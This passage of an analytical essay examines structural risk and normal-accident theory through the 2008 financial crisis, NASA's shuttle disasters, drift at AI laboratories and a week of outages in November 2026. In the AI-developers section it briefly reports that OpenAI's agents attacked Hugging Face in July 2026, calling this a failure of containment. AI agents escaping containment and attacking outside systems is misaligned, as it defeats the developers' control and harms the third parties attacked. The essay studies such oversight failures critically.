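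The result depends on the pathways being equally likely. If one of them accounted for half of the risk, closing it would halve the risk, and the two versions of the test would nearly agree. Repeated accidents help to distinguish these cases. With 1,000 equally likely pathways, the chance that a second accident follows the same one as the first is 1 in 1,000. Virginia's two load losses both began when data centres disconnected from the grid after a fault on a power line, which suggests that this pathway carries far more than a thousandth of the risk and is well worth closing.

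### Who counts as one actor

If one company owns the whole plant, it can add slack throughout and cut the risk by nine-tenths. Because a single actor can do this, the risk is not structural even on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version.

Now suppose that each of the same 1,000 pathways runs through the systems of two out of ten companies. Each company could then close 200 pathways, which would cut the total risk by a fifth. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold for how much one actor must be able to reduce the risk, so it is unclear whether a fifth is enough. As with the ten companies' buffers, a company may also have no reason to close its pathways alone.

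The pathways are the same whether one company owns the system or ten do. Whether the risk passes the test therefore depends on whether one actor owns the whole system, and ownership is part of social structure. An engineer with a complete drawing of the connections still can't tell from it whether the risk passes.

If a government counts as one actor, a single law could add slack to every system in the country, and hardly any domestic risk would be structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe evidently did not intend that, because they treated laws, agencies and courts as ways of changing the structure. They thought the biggest practical obstacle to such changes within a country was usually that regulators lacked money and competence.

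It seems best to count only the actors inside the system and leave out anyone whose job is to set terms for them. By that rule, the risk in Virginia is structural even though regulators could reduce it. Where no regulator exists, as between states, Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to shared norms and institutions. These need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and political means of punishing violations. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rival countries have sometimes managed this.

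### Who chose the architecture

An owner who could make a system safer may also be the one who made it dangerous. Perrow separated complexity and coupling from power when he explained Three Mile Island, but he did not think that dangerous systems arise by themselves. In a passage from *Normal Accidents* that CAIDA, an internet research group, reproduces, he wrote that the problems lie in systems "that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned", not in individual motives or errors, or even in political ideologies.

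In his 2012 essay, Perrow contrasted vertically integrated systems, which join their parts closely for efficiency, with modular ones. A modular system is divided into units, so that a failure in one does not spread and engineers can test each separately. His example was the 19th-century American textile industry. New England's mills were huge, integrated and very profitable, but vulnerable to fires, floods and economic downturns. Around Philadelphia, an industry of equal size consisted of small firms, and workers whose employer ran out of orders moved to another one nearby.

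Perrow attributed much of the difference to law. Massachusetts favoured accumulating capital, which let wealthy Bostonians build giant mills, while Pennsylvania favoured investment in public services, which left less capital for private ventures. Social structure therefore helped determine the architecture. Modularity did not protect Philadelphia from competition from abroad and from the American South, and both industries declined slowly from the end of the century.

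Perrow nevertheless distinguished the choice of design from the cause of a particular accident. His requirement that everybody must have tried hard to be safe is, in effect, another single-actor test, but it concerns whether each actor tried to prevent the harm rather than whether one could have. The gas release at the chemical plant can meet this requirement even though the cleaner could have prevented it. Fukushima can't, because TEPCO, the plant's operator, admitted 20 months later that it had ignored warnings, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly.

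### Smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow gave power a much larger role. According to a review in American Scientist (2008), he traced the vulnerability of the United States to concentrations of energy (such as dams and explosive or toxic substances), of population, and of economic and political power. *Risky business*, Lewis Branscomb's review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the link between power and architecture. Deregulation had helped private firms combine their operations to save money, which left infrastructure less able to withstand a failure.

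Perrow wanted stronger, more centralised regulation of smaller, more scattered operations, but doubted that this was politically possible. He also expected little from reforming organisations or their managers. He therefore recommended shrinking the targets, so that inevitable failures do less damage. *Thinking about disaster*, a blog post about the book, mentions one target he often returned to, railway wagons that carry 90 tons of chlorine at a time through densely populated areas.

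Suppose a depot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. The owner replaces it with ten depots a tenth of the size, each just as likely to explode and able to kill 100. The average toll is one death a year either way. Explosions become ten times as frequent, but none kills more than 100 people. Smaller targets therefore limit the worst case without necessarily saving lives on average.

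American Scientist's reviewer made the related objection that spreading people and infrastructure out only moves the risk to other places, other people or later times, and ignores why people and industry settled where they did. Perrow's partial answer was to make owners buy flood or earthquake insurance at a realistic price, so that fewer would build in dangerous places.

Branscomb's objection is harder to answer. If executives have other priorities and governments fail to regulate, there is no reason to expect them to shrink the targets either. He also thought market forces would not lead firms to make themselves less vulnerable unless government helped keep the competition between them fair.

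Dispersal among small firms can also leave a system without an owner able to redesign it. This matters a great deal if the firms' systems react to each other automatically, but little if they have few connections, as in Philadelphia, because each failure then stays where it started.

### Was the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident?

After the 2008 financial crisis, sociologists disagreed directly about the roles of the financial system's architecture and people's conduct. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argued that finance had become highly complex and tightly coupled. In their account, a component failed when unusually many people defaulted on their mortgages, which set off interactions that neither financial elites nor government officials were equipped to control.

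Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, reached a similar conclusion and described the connections in more detail. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts, sold investors securities backed by the pools, called collateralised debt obligations, and then made further securities out of those. In a credit default swap, one party makes regular payments to another in return for compensation if a debt goes bad. Sellers of swaps did not have to set aside enough capital to cover their possible losses, so there was little slack. One seller, the insurer AIG, cost taxpayers $180 billion. The products' designers often worked in a separate division far from headquarters, and nobody had a coherent view of the whole.

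Guillén and Suárez attributed this architecture to political, regulatory and organisational decisions, mainly in the 1990s. They also described incentives, such as bonuses that rewarded bank staff for revenue rather than profit, and fees that a firm could collect while passing the risk to someone else.

In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) rejected the application of his own theory to the financial crisis. He agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that this only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. He attributed the crisis to key people who knew what risks they were creating for their firms, their clients and society. He also rejected the explanation that elites were victims of prevailing ideologies, because he thought they had shaped those ideologies to serve themselves.

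Perrow's evidence, in his 2012 essay, was the number of warnings, which came from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, investors such as Warren Buffett and thousands of press articles. He also noted that Goldman Sachs had bet against loans it was selling to its clients. This is strong evidence that some people expected the mortgages to fail, but weaker evidence that they knew how the failure would spread. In 2007, according to Guillén and Suárez, the International Monetary Fund still described financial institutions as "sufficiently capitalized, diversified and profitable to absorb direct losses". A bank could be right about bad mortgages and still not foresee that banks would stop lending to each other, as they did that summer.

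Perrow and his opponents were therefore partly explaining different steps of the financial crisis. Knowingly selling bad loans was misconduct, and the freezing of credit between banks resembles a system accident. These descriptions don't settle whether the risk was structural. If one bank had heeded the warnings and stopped selling mortgage securities, it would have given up the fees, and the risk would hardly have changed, because the many firms that had copied the early innovators would have carried on. Widespread misconduct and structural risk are compatible on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version of the test.

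The proposed remedies differ less than the explanations. Palmer and Maher wanted to restructure finance to reduce both complexity and coupling, but expected powerful interests to resist, partly because it is hard to label those responsible as wrongdoers. Guillén and Suárez would have kept the U.S. system complex and innovative but greatly reduced its coupling. Perrow praised the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking, which the government ended in 1999, for providing a degree of modularity.

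### How NASA came to accept danger

Perrow inferred from the warnings before 2008 that people knew what they were doing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA that a warning may mean something different to the people who receive it. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan 2004) recounts how she reached this conclusion by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The night before, engineers at a contractor had objected to launching in the cold, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission concluded that the decision-making was flawed, and many people believed that the managers had knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule.

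Vaughan began with the same belief, because she wanted a case of misconduct for a book. In the 13th month of her research, she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle's booster rockets after hot gas badly damaged the rubber seals in their joints. A manager then waived the constraint before every later flight. The commissioners thought he had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review. An engineer's memo that warned of "catastrophe" also seemed less alarming inside the agency, because that was the official category for the failure of more than 700 shuttle parts.

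She called the process she found the normalisation of deviance. After a flight, engineers would find damage to the seals, treat it as a possible sign of danger, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, that judgement became a precedent for accepting more damage. For years, managers and engineers, including the engineers who opposed the last launch, agreed on these decisions.

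Vaughan's explanation has three parts, and she thought that no one of them would have been enough:

- **Production of culture:** each decision to fly strengthened a shared belief that the damage was acceptable.
- **Culture of production:** cuts by the White House and Congress had made NASA operate more like a business, so people took compromises between safety, cost and schedule for granted.
- **Structural secrecy:** the organisation's layout hid how serious the problem was. Engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review, but the top level received two pages and a ten-minute summary.

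The culture of production comes from social structure, whereas structural secrecy comes largely from system architecture, here the layout of an organisation. Vaughan described them separately, so a reader can see that neither a larger budget nor a longer summary would by itself have fixed both the tight schedule and the short summary.

One manager could have prevented the *Challenger* disaster by postponing the launch, but later events are better evidence about the level of risk. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, reports that the managers responsible for the decision took early retirement or moved to other jobs, and that NASA rewrote its procedures, reviewed its list of critical parts and brought astronauts into management. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of foam struck the craft. The technical cause was different, but foam had come loose on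 earlier flights and engineers had repeatedly accepted it, much as they had accepted the damaged seals.

Vaughan gives several reasons why the reforms failed. NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the commission had recommended, and local safety staff still depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. The White House and Congress also cut NASA's budget and gave the agency a space station to build. NASA's leaders could not have removed those pressures alone. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* told the White House and Congress to recognise the part their decisions had played.

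This is the nearest thing to a practical trial of the single-actor test, but NASA changed many things at once, and two accidents are a small sample. Vaughan acknowledges that any disasters the reforms prevented are invisible in hindsight. She also worked on the board's staff, and the board compared its evidence with her earlier book, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

Her account does not excuse everyone who ignores a warning. NASA's engineers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly, but a bank that bets against the loans it is selling does not believe they are sound. Her account therefore does not refute Perrow's reading of the financial crisis on this point.

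### Applying Vaughan's account to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues applied normalisation of deviance to AI developers in September 2026. They argued that the leading laboratories show four mechanisms at once, where each of their historical cases mainly illustrated one or two:

- **Production pressure:** companies and countries compete to be first, so people who urge caution have to prove their case.
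- **False assurance from past success:** each release that causes no disaster makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety teams may document a concern that never reaches, or never influences, those who decide on a release.
- **Weak independent oversight:** developers define, carry out and enforce most of the tests that are meant to restrain them.

Barkett and colleagues chose disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also note that AI researchers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They caution that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies are consistent with drift but do not prove it, since organisations learning under difficult conditions could show the same pattern.

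Barkett and colleagues cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The attack shows that containment failed. To show drift as well, they would need evidence that the company had seen smaller escapes, judged them acceptable and carried on, as NASA did with damage to the shuttle's seals. They do not provide any.

They do propose a way to tell learning from drift. If a developer is learning, its policy revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas under drift they should follow competitive events and become more permissive. For example, dropping a test before release looks like learning if it happens soon after a study finds that the test detects nothing, but like drift if it happens a week after a rival's launch.

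Rivals launch models so often that a revision can follow a launch by coincidence. If major launches come at random about once a month, a revision on an arbitrary date has a 63% chance of falling within a month after one. Researchers would need to show that permissive revisions fall within a month after a launch more often than that, and more often than strict revisions do.

A developer acting alone could adopt some of the proposed remedies. It could let its safety staff report outside the chain of command that decides on releases, answer their objections in writing, and require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. These changes would make its own failures less likely but would not remove competition among developers. At NASA, the reforms that depended on the agency alone weakened under outside pressure.

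Barkett and colleagues therefore also recommended outside bodies, including evaluators that developers do not fund, an anonymous reporting system like aviation's, and an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB. If these bodies could examine uneventful releases as well as failures, they would supply evidence missing from the three historical cases, which all ended in disaster.

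## What is missed when the two meanings are merged: the outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations had computer outages within a week in November 2026, beginning with Microsoft on Thursday the 12th. Many people suspected hackers or a rogue AI. Officials and journalists soon preferred another explanation, that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to ship far more fixes, and some of the fixes go wrong. In this explanation, which uses both meanings of "structure", pressure on companies (social structure) caused failures that spread through connections between computers (system architecture). The published accounts support the claim that failures spread through these connections much better than the claim that pressure on companies caused them.

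### Microsoft's email service

People reach Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, through gateway servers that pass on each connection. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in the gateway software that made a server stop responding under certain heavy loads. The defect came with a fix that Microsoft had written specially for the gateways and began to roll out in July.

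According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that the company released the July fix in stages over several weeks and ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The load tests missed the defect because it is worse on powerful machines, and the tests used weaker machines than many of the servers in service.

Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, the meetings service, had moved onto the gateways that also carry email. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft wrote that these conditions together would have been harmless without the defect.

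When a server fails, Microsoft's systems automatically send its users to healthy ones. This usually keeps the service running, but here the added traffic pushed the healthy servers towards the same defect. If total traffic stays constant, each remaining server carries 16% more than usual when 14% of servers are missing, and five times the usual amount when 80% are missing. People Matters' *Over 80 pc of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the defect reached the whole fleet in under two hours. A separate fault kept internal barriers from confining the failure to one group of servers.

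Recovery was slow because servers that came back online received a backlog of connections and stopped again. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote an update and applied it to groups of servers, restarting each machine twice. Email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

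### The grounding of US flights

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control over a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris owns and maintains. On 13 November the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed its older equipment. Radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m., according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers guided them to landing with the radios and radars that still worked.

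The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to Congress on 1 December, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre, and on 21 October its technicians had failed to install a router at El Dorado, Arkansas. When they returned on 13 November, the router still would not configure properly because the fibre line had a fault that nobody had found. A technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

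The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that at least 68 of these devices had previously been added to the network without problems. Both companies may be right, since a device can work as configured and still be incompatible with the equipment at the other end of the line.

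### Workday, Chase and the rest

Workday, whose payroll and personnel software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, went partly offline on 13 November after a test of its disaster backup systems. According to customer notices quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Workday Down?*, those systems unexpectedly connected to the live databases and left some data "in an inconsistent state". The short circuit in the testing device on the Ranger lunar probe was similar, since there too equipment meant to prevent trouble made a harmful connection.

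On 16 November JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions for several hours. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes a spokesman who blamed a software bug and said it was "not a systemic issue", because other banks had delays only in their dealings with Chase. He used "systemic" to describe how far the harm reached. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports third-hand that an FBI official, cited by Fox Business, traced the fault to software the bank had released that morning.

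Less is public about the other three. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that United Airlines lost, for half an hour, several applications its pilots use, and that the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information. Apple also had a disruption. In each case, the only explanation given was a technical problem.

### Did hurried patches cause the outages?

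Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said in an interview that the authorities believed the outages happened because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. The usual evidence for this comes from Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Microsoft reportedly fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, as AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos found flaws faster. Entrepreneur, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, concluded that a system upgrade had gone wrong in most of the outages.

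A faulty upgrade may not be a security patch, let alone a rushed one. The figure of 1,400 is also a count of flaws, not updates. If Microsoft bundles the fixes into one monthly package, its customers install as many packages as before, each with about eight times as many fixes. The figure doesn't show how long anyone tested those fixes.

| Outage | Change that came before it | Evidence of a hurried patch |
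|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A fix for the gateways, released from July | None; the release took weeks and worked for over three months |
| FAA | A new router | The technician forced the installation, but it was not a patch |
| Workday | A test of backup systems | None; the company blamed the test |
| Chase | A software release that morning, by a third-hand report | Unknown; the bank confirmed only a bug |
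| United, National Security Agency, Apple | Not public | Unknown |

No one has established that a hurried patch was involved in any of the seven outages. The evidence is strongest for Chase, but even if the FBI official was right, nobody outside the bank knows what the release contained or how long the bank had tested it. It is not publicly clear whether Microsoft's July fix closed a security flaw.

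Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubted that AI was linked to the outages. She told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that cascading failures had happened for decades and that the incidents had very little in common. Walker accepted that AI might have contributed indirectly, by speeding up both the writing of code and the race to patch it.

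### The outages as accidents

The accident view explains much of what the organisations reported. Microsoft's defect had been in place for months, and Bedford described "a dormant vulnerability" in the design of the FAA's network. In both cases the fault did no harm until other conditions coincided with it, and then automatic equipment spread the failure faster than people could understand it. Microsoft took about three hours to establish that it was short of working servers rather than facing a surge in traffic.

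Perrow would probably not have put all these outages in one category. Microsoft's defect combined with the Teams traffic and the missing capacity in an unanticipated way, which fits his definition of a system accident. But the failure spread in a familiar way, because engineers have long known that traffic from failed servers can overload the rest, and Microsoft had built barriers against it. The FAA outage also involved an unexpected interaction, between a faulty line, a new router and older equipment, but it fits his stricter test less well because a technician went ahead after an earlier attempt had failed.

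The people and organisations affected had very different amounts of slack. Payments between Chase and other banks could wait a few hours, and the other banks' own systems kept working. Some of Microsoft's customers had no such slack. In Brazil, lawyers need codes sent by email to file documents online, so the National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and cites an estimate that the outage caused losses of about $7 billion.

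All the documented harm spread through dependencies, and no organisation identified incentives as a channel in its published account. Microsoft also owned all the servers in its cascade, so it could have strengthened the barriers between them without anyone else's agreement. The argument about ten companies that each remove a buffer therefore doesn't apply to that cascade.

### The pressure to patch

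The structural reading concerns the conditions in which operators decide how long to test. AI models can find and exploit flaws quickly, so attackers may soon discover a flaw that an operator is slow to fix. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, told Deutscher that companies were under growing pressure to deploy fixes quickly, often without fully understanding the effects on connected systems. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible.

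A small calculation shows how it could affect a careful operator. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. An outage causes a loss of 1,000 units, and so does an attack through the unpatched flaw. At first, each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of an attack. AI tools then raise that chance to 0.4%.

| Days of testing | Chance that the patch causes an outage | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
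|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 7 | **13** |
| 3 | 0.25% | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 0.125% | **5.25** | 17.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625% | 5.6 | 20.6 |

The operator's best choice falls from four days of testing to two, and each patch becomes four times as likely to cause an outage. If the operator also ships 200 patches a year instead of 100, it goes from about one such outage every eight years to one a year. The operator has not become careless, since returning to four days alone would raise its expected cost from 13 to 17.25 and would not slow the discovery of flaws. This meets the single-actor test for structural risk, at least until somebody changes how quickly attackers learn of flaws or how much testing costs operators.

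The calculation assumes that more testing finds more faults. That was not true of Microsoft's defect, because another month of tests on the same weak machines would have missed it too. In July, Microsoft needed to test with a heavier load on newer hardware, and probably did not need more time.

### How incentives could tighten the coupling

If the pressure to patch is real, it would make the accidents described above more likely and larger. Testing time is a form of slack because it separates a mistake in the code from the people who depend on the code, and staged release is another form. Suppose a company releases a patch to a tenth of its servers at a time, and a fault takes two days to appear. If each stage lasts two days, the fault appears when a tenth of the servers have the patch. If the company shortens each stage to half a day, four tenths have the patch by then.

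Frequent patching can also reduce spare capacity, since engineers often have to take a server out of service to update it. In the toy cascade, this would raise *q*, the chance that one failure causes another, and could push the network over its threshold.

More patches also add complexity. Ten recent changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and 20 form 190, so engineers looking for the cause of an outage have about four times as many pairs to consider. Older changes are also harder to undo, as Microsoft found with a fix from July.

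Architecture can also influence incentives. After the FAA's old network failed, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, nearly doubled his request for money to replace it, to $50 billion. Replacing old equipment should make the network safer in the long run, but a faster programme means more installations like the one at El Dorado and more pressure on technicians to finish each one.

Each step from incentives to coupling is plausible, but the published accounts of the November outages establish none of them. Microsoft's planned maintenance reduced its capacity, but the company did not connect the maintenance with security patches. Someone who already calls both incentives and coupling "structural" may not notice that the link between them still needs evidence.

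### Which remedy fits, and who can apply it

Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones, so that a failure stays within one zone, and to change how Teams traffic moves during a failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists both changes among the lessons the company drew. They are the same kind of remedy as the modular design engineers recommend for power grids, and Microsoft can make them itself.

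These measures would not relieve the pressure to patch. That would require several parties to act together. AI developers could give software companies more notice before a flaw becomes public, and software companies could separate urgent fixes from those that can wait for longer tests. But more notice would not have strengthened the barriers between Microsoft's servers. A regulator who hears only that the outages had a structural cause might choose one remedy and leave the other problem unsolved.

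Customers can apply a third kind of remedy by keeping another way of working. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that England's NHS Supply Chain kept its warehouses and transport running, while its suppliers could use a portal and its staff could telephone customers. In New Zealand, Hamilton's city council kept its online services closed over the weekend while staff checked each one, although Microsoft had already begun to restore its own services.

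The council's checks would matter more if AI agents did the work. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent could lose its connection just after a supplier accepts an order, then place the order again when the connection returns. Eurasia Review recommends that agents prepare such orders but not carry them out until a person has confirmed what happened. Hospitals can add that slack without waiting for Microsoft or a regulator.

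### Who chose to run without slack

Bedford told Congress that air traffic control had "been broken for 25 years", and added, "It's all of our fault." A structural explanation can support this kind of answer because it spreads responsibility over many people and many years, but the record contains more specific decisions.

In September 2025 a failure of data lines stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA said that L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked. The FAA's account blames its contractor, so it needs independent confirmation, but it shows that the agency knew it had reason to doubt the contractor's checks 14 months before the national ground stop. After that stop, Bedford promised Congress "better surveillance on our contractor".

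Lack of money is only part of the explanation. In December 2025 Bedford called the FAA's facilities "grossly archaic, obsolete and relatively unsustainable" and said that most of the $4 billion a year meant for modernisation went on keeping old systems running (FedScoop, *FAA head details air traffic control modernization progress, next steps*, 2025). A year later, lawmakers pointed out that the FAA still had billions unspent from an earlier $12.5 billion. Bedford replied that about $3.5 billion of it was for costs that would arise later, and that other large payments were not yet due (TPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The phrase "all of our fault" does not distinguish Congress's decision about the size of the budget from the FAA's decision about how closely to watch its contractor.

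Microsoft also had a choice about slack. It could move Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint off the faulty gateways, and it restored them earlier than Exchange Online, which had no second route. The public accounts do not explain whether Microsoft ran its email service this way because of cost, technical difficulty or something else. The reason matters to Perrow's argument, because he thought that powerful people had built dangerous systems and could change them.

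### Inevitable failure or decision

Blaming the outages on complexity can make them sound unavoidable. In The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said each incident had its own explanation but all pointed to "the complexity and fragility of the systems that we depend on every day". Windows Central called Microsoft's outage a perfect storm.

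Perrow's theory gives good reason to expect some hidden defects in software as large as Microsoft's. That doesn't mean a defect had to disable 80% of the servers, because the company had designed barriers to prevent this and they failed. Engineers also chose which machines to use in their tests. Lamanna attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance, whose timing somebody chooses.

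At El Dorado, 23 days passed between the failed installation and the second attempt. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone investigated the first failure during that time. If someone did and missed the faulty line, the case is closer to Perrow's idea of people who try hard and fail anyway. If nobody looked, the ground stop resulted more from a decision to go ahead, and the next question would be what pressed the technicians to make it.

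### What evidence would confirm each claim

Engineers can test the accident reading by reproducing the failure. Microsoft could run the defective software on its newest servers with the traffic from 12 November. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise could connect the same two types of router over a line with the same fault, which might also settle their dispute.

Reproducing a failure can't show why a company tested too little. To learn that, researchers would need to know how long operators spent testing fixes, both before and after AI tools sped up the discovery of flaws, and whether the hurried fixes failed more often. Companies have these records but rarely publish them.

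Counts of outages give a rough check. Walker reported that Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, where five is typical. If major outages occur independently at an average of five a month, about a quarter of months will have three or fewer. If hurried patches had doubled the average to ten, only about one month in a hundred would. The count is hard to reconcile with a large general rise in major outages, but it can't rule out a smaller one, or a rise in outages that Downdetector does not class as major.

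Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributed the year's main outages mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. At Cloudflare, for example, an automated clean-up job in February treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. Some bugs may have come from hurried fixes, but a list of outages doesn't show how many.

| Reading | Remedy | Responsible party | Evidence that would confirm it |
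|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: a hidden defect spread between Microsoft's servers | Smaller failure zones; load tests on the newest machines | Microsoft | The defect stops the same machines under the same traffic |
| Accident: a new router flooded the FAA's network | Changed router software; a check of the line before installation | L3Harris, the manufacturer and the FAA | The flood recurs on a test network with the same faulty line |
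| Accident: customers had no other way to work | Separate channels; human checks before work resumes | Customers | Customers with alternatives lost less than similar ones without |
| Structural: faster discovery of flaws shortens testing | More notice before flaws become public; shared tests | AI developers and software companies together, or a regulator | Testing times fell as discoveries rose, and hurried fixes failed more often |
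| Structural: budgets and contracts left the FAA's network without slack | Steady funding; contracts that penalise untested backups | Congress and the FAA | Records show that officials knew of weak backups and put off repairs for lack of money or of any penalty |

### The case for one word

Some writers would use one word for both meanings because incentives and architecture influence each other. Someone who studies only the connections will repair this month's fault but miss the pressure that produces the next one, while someone who studies only the pressure won't know where it will break the system. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that people were cutting out cross-checks, tests and safeguards in the push to make systems faster and cheaper. His remark covers both the pressure and the lost slack, and it would be less useful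 if it left out either one.

This is a good argument for studying the two together. Kilian tries to do this with the category of feedback loops, which would include the possible loop between patching and outages. A broad word also does little harm as the title of a conference or a research fund, where nobody has to choose a remedy yet.

But the claim that incentives feed architecture is about two things, and each needs its own name. Testing the claim means measuring them separately, which researchers could do here by comparing testing times with the rate at which fixes fail. If one word covers both, people can easily take strong evidence for one half of the claim as support for the other. Clayton's explanation shows this danger. The outages were real, and several followed changes to software or equipment, so it was easy to believe that a flood of security patches had caused them. The best-documented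 of these changes were a fix that Microsoft released over several weeks and a router that a technician forced onto a faulty line.
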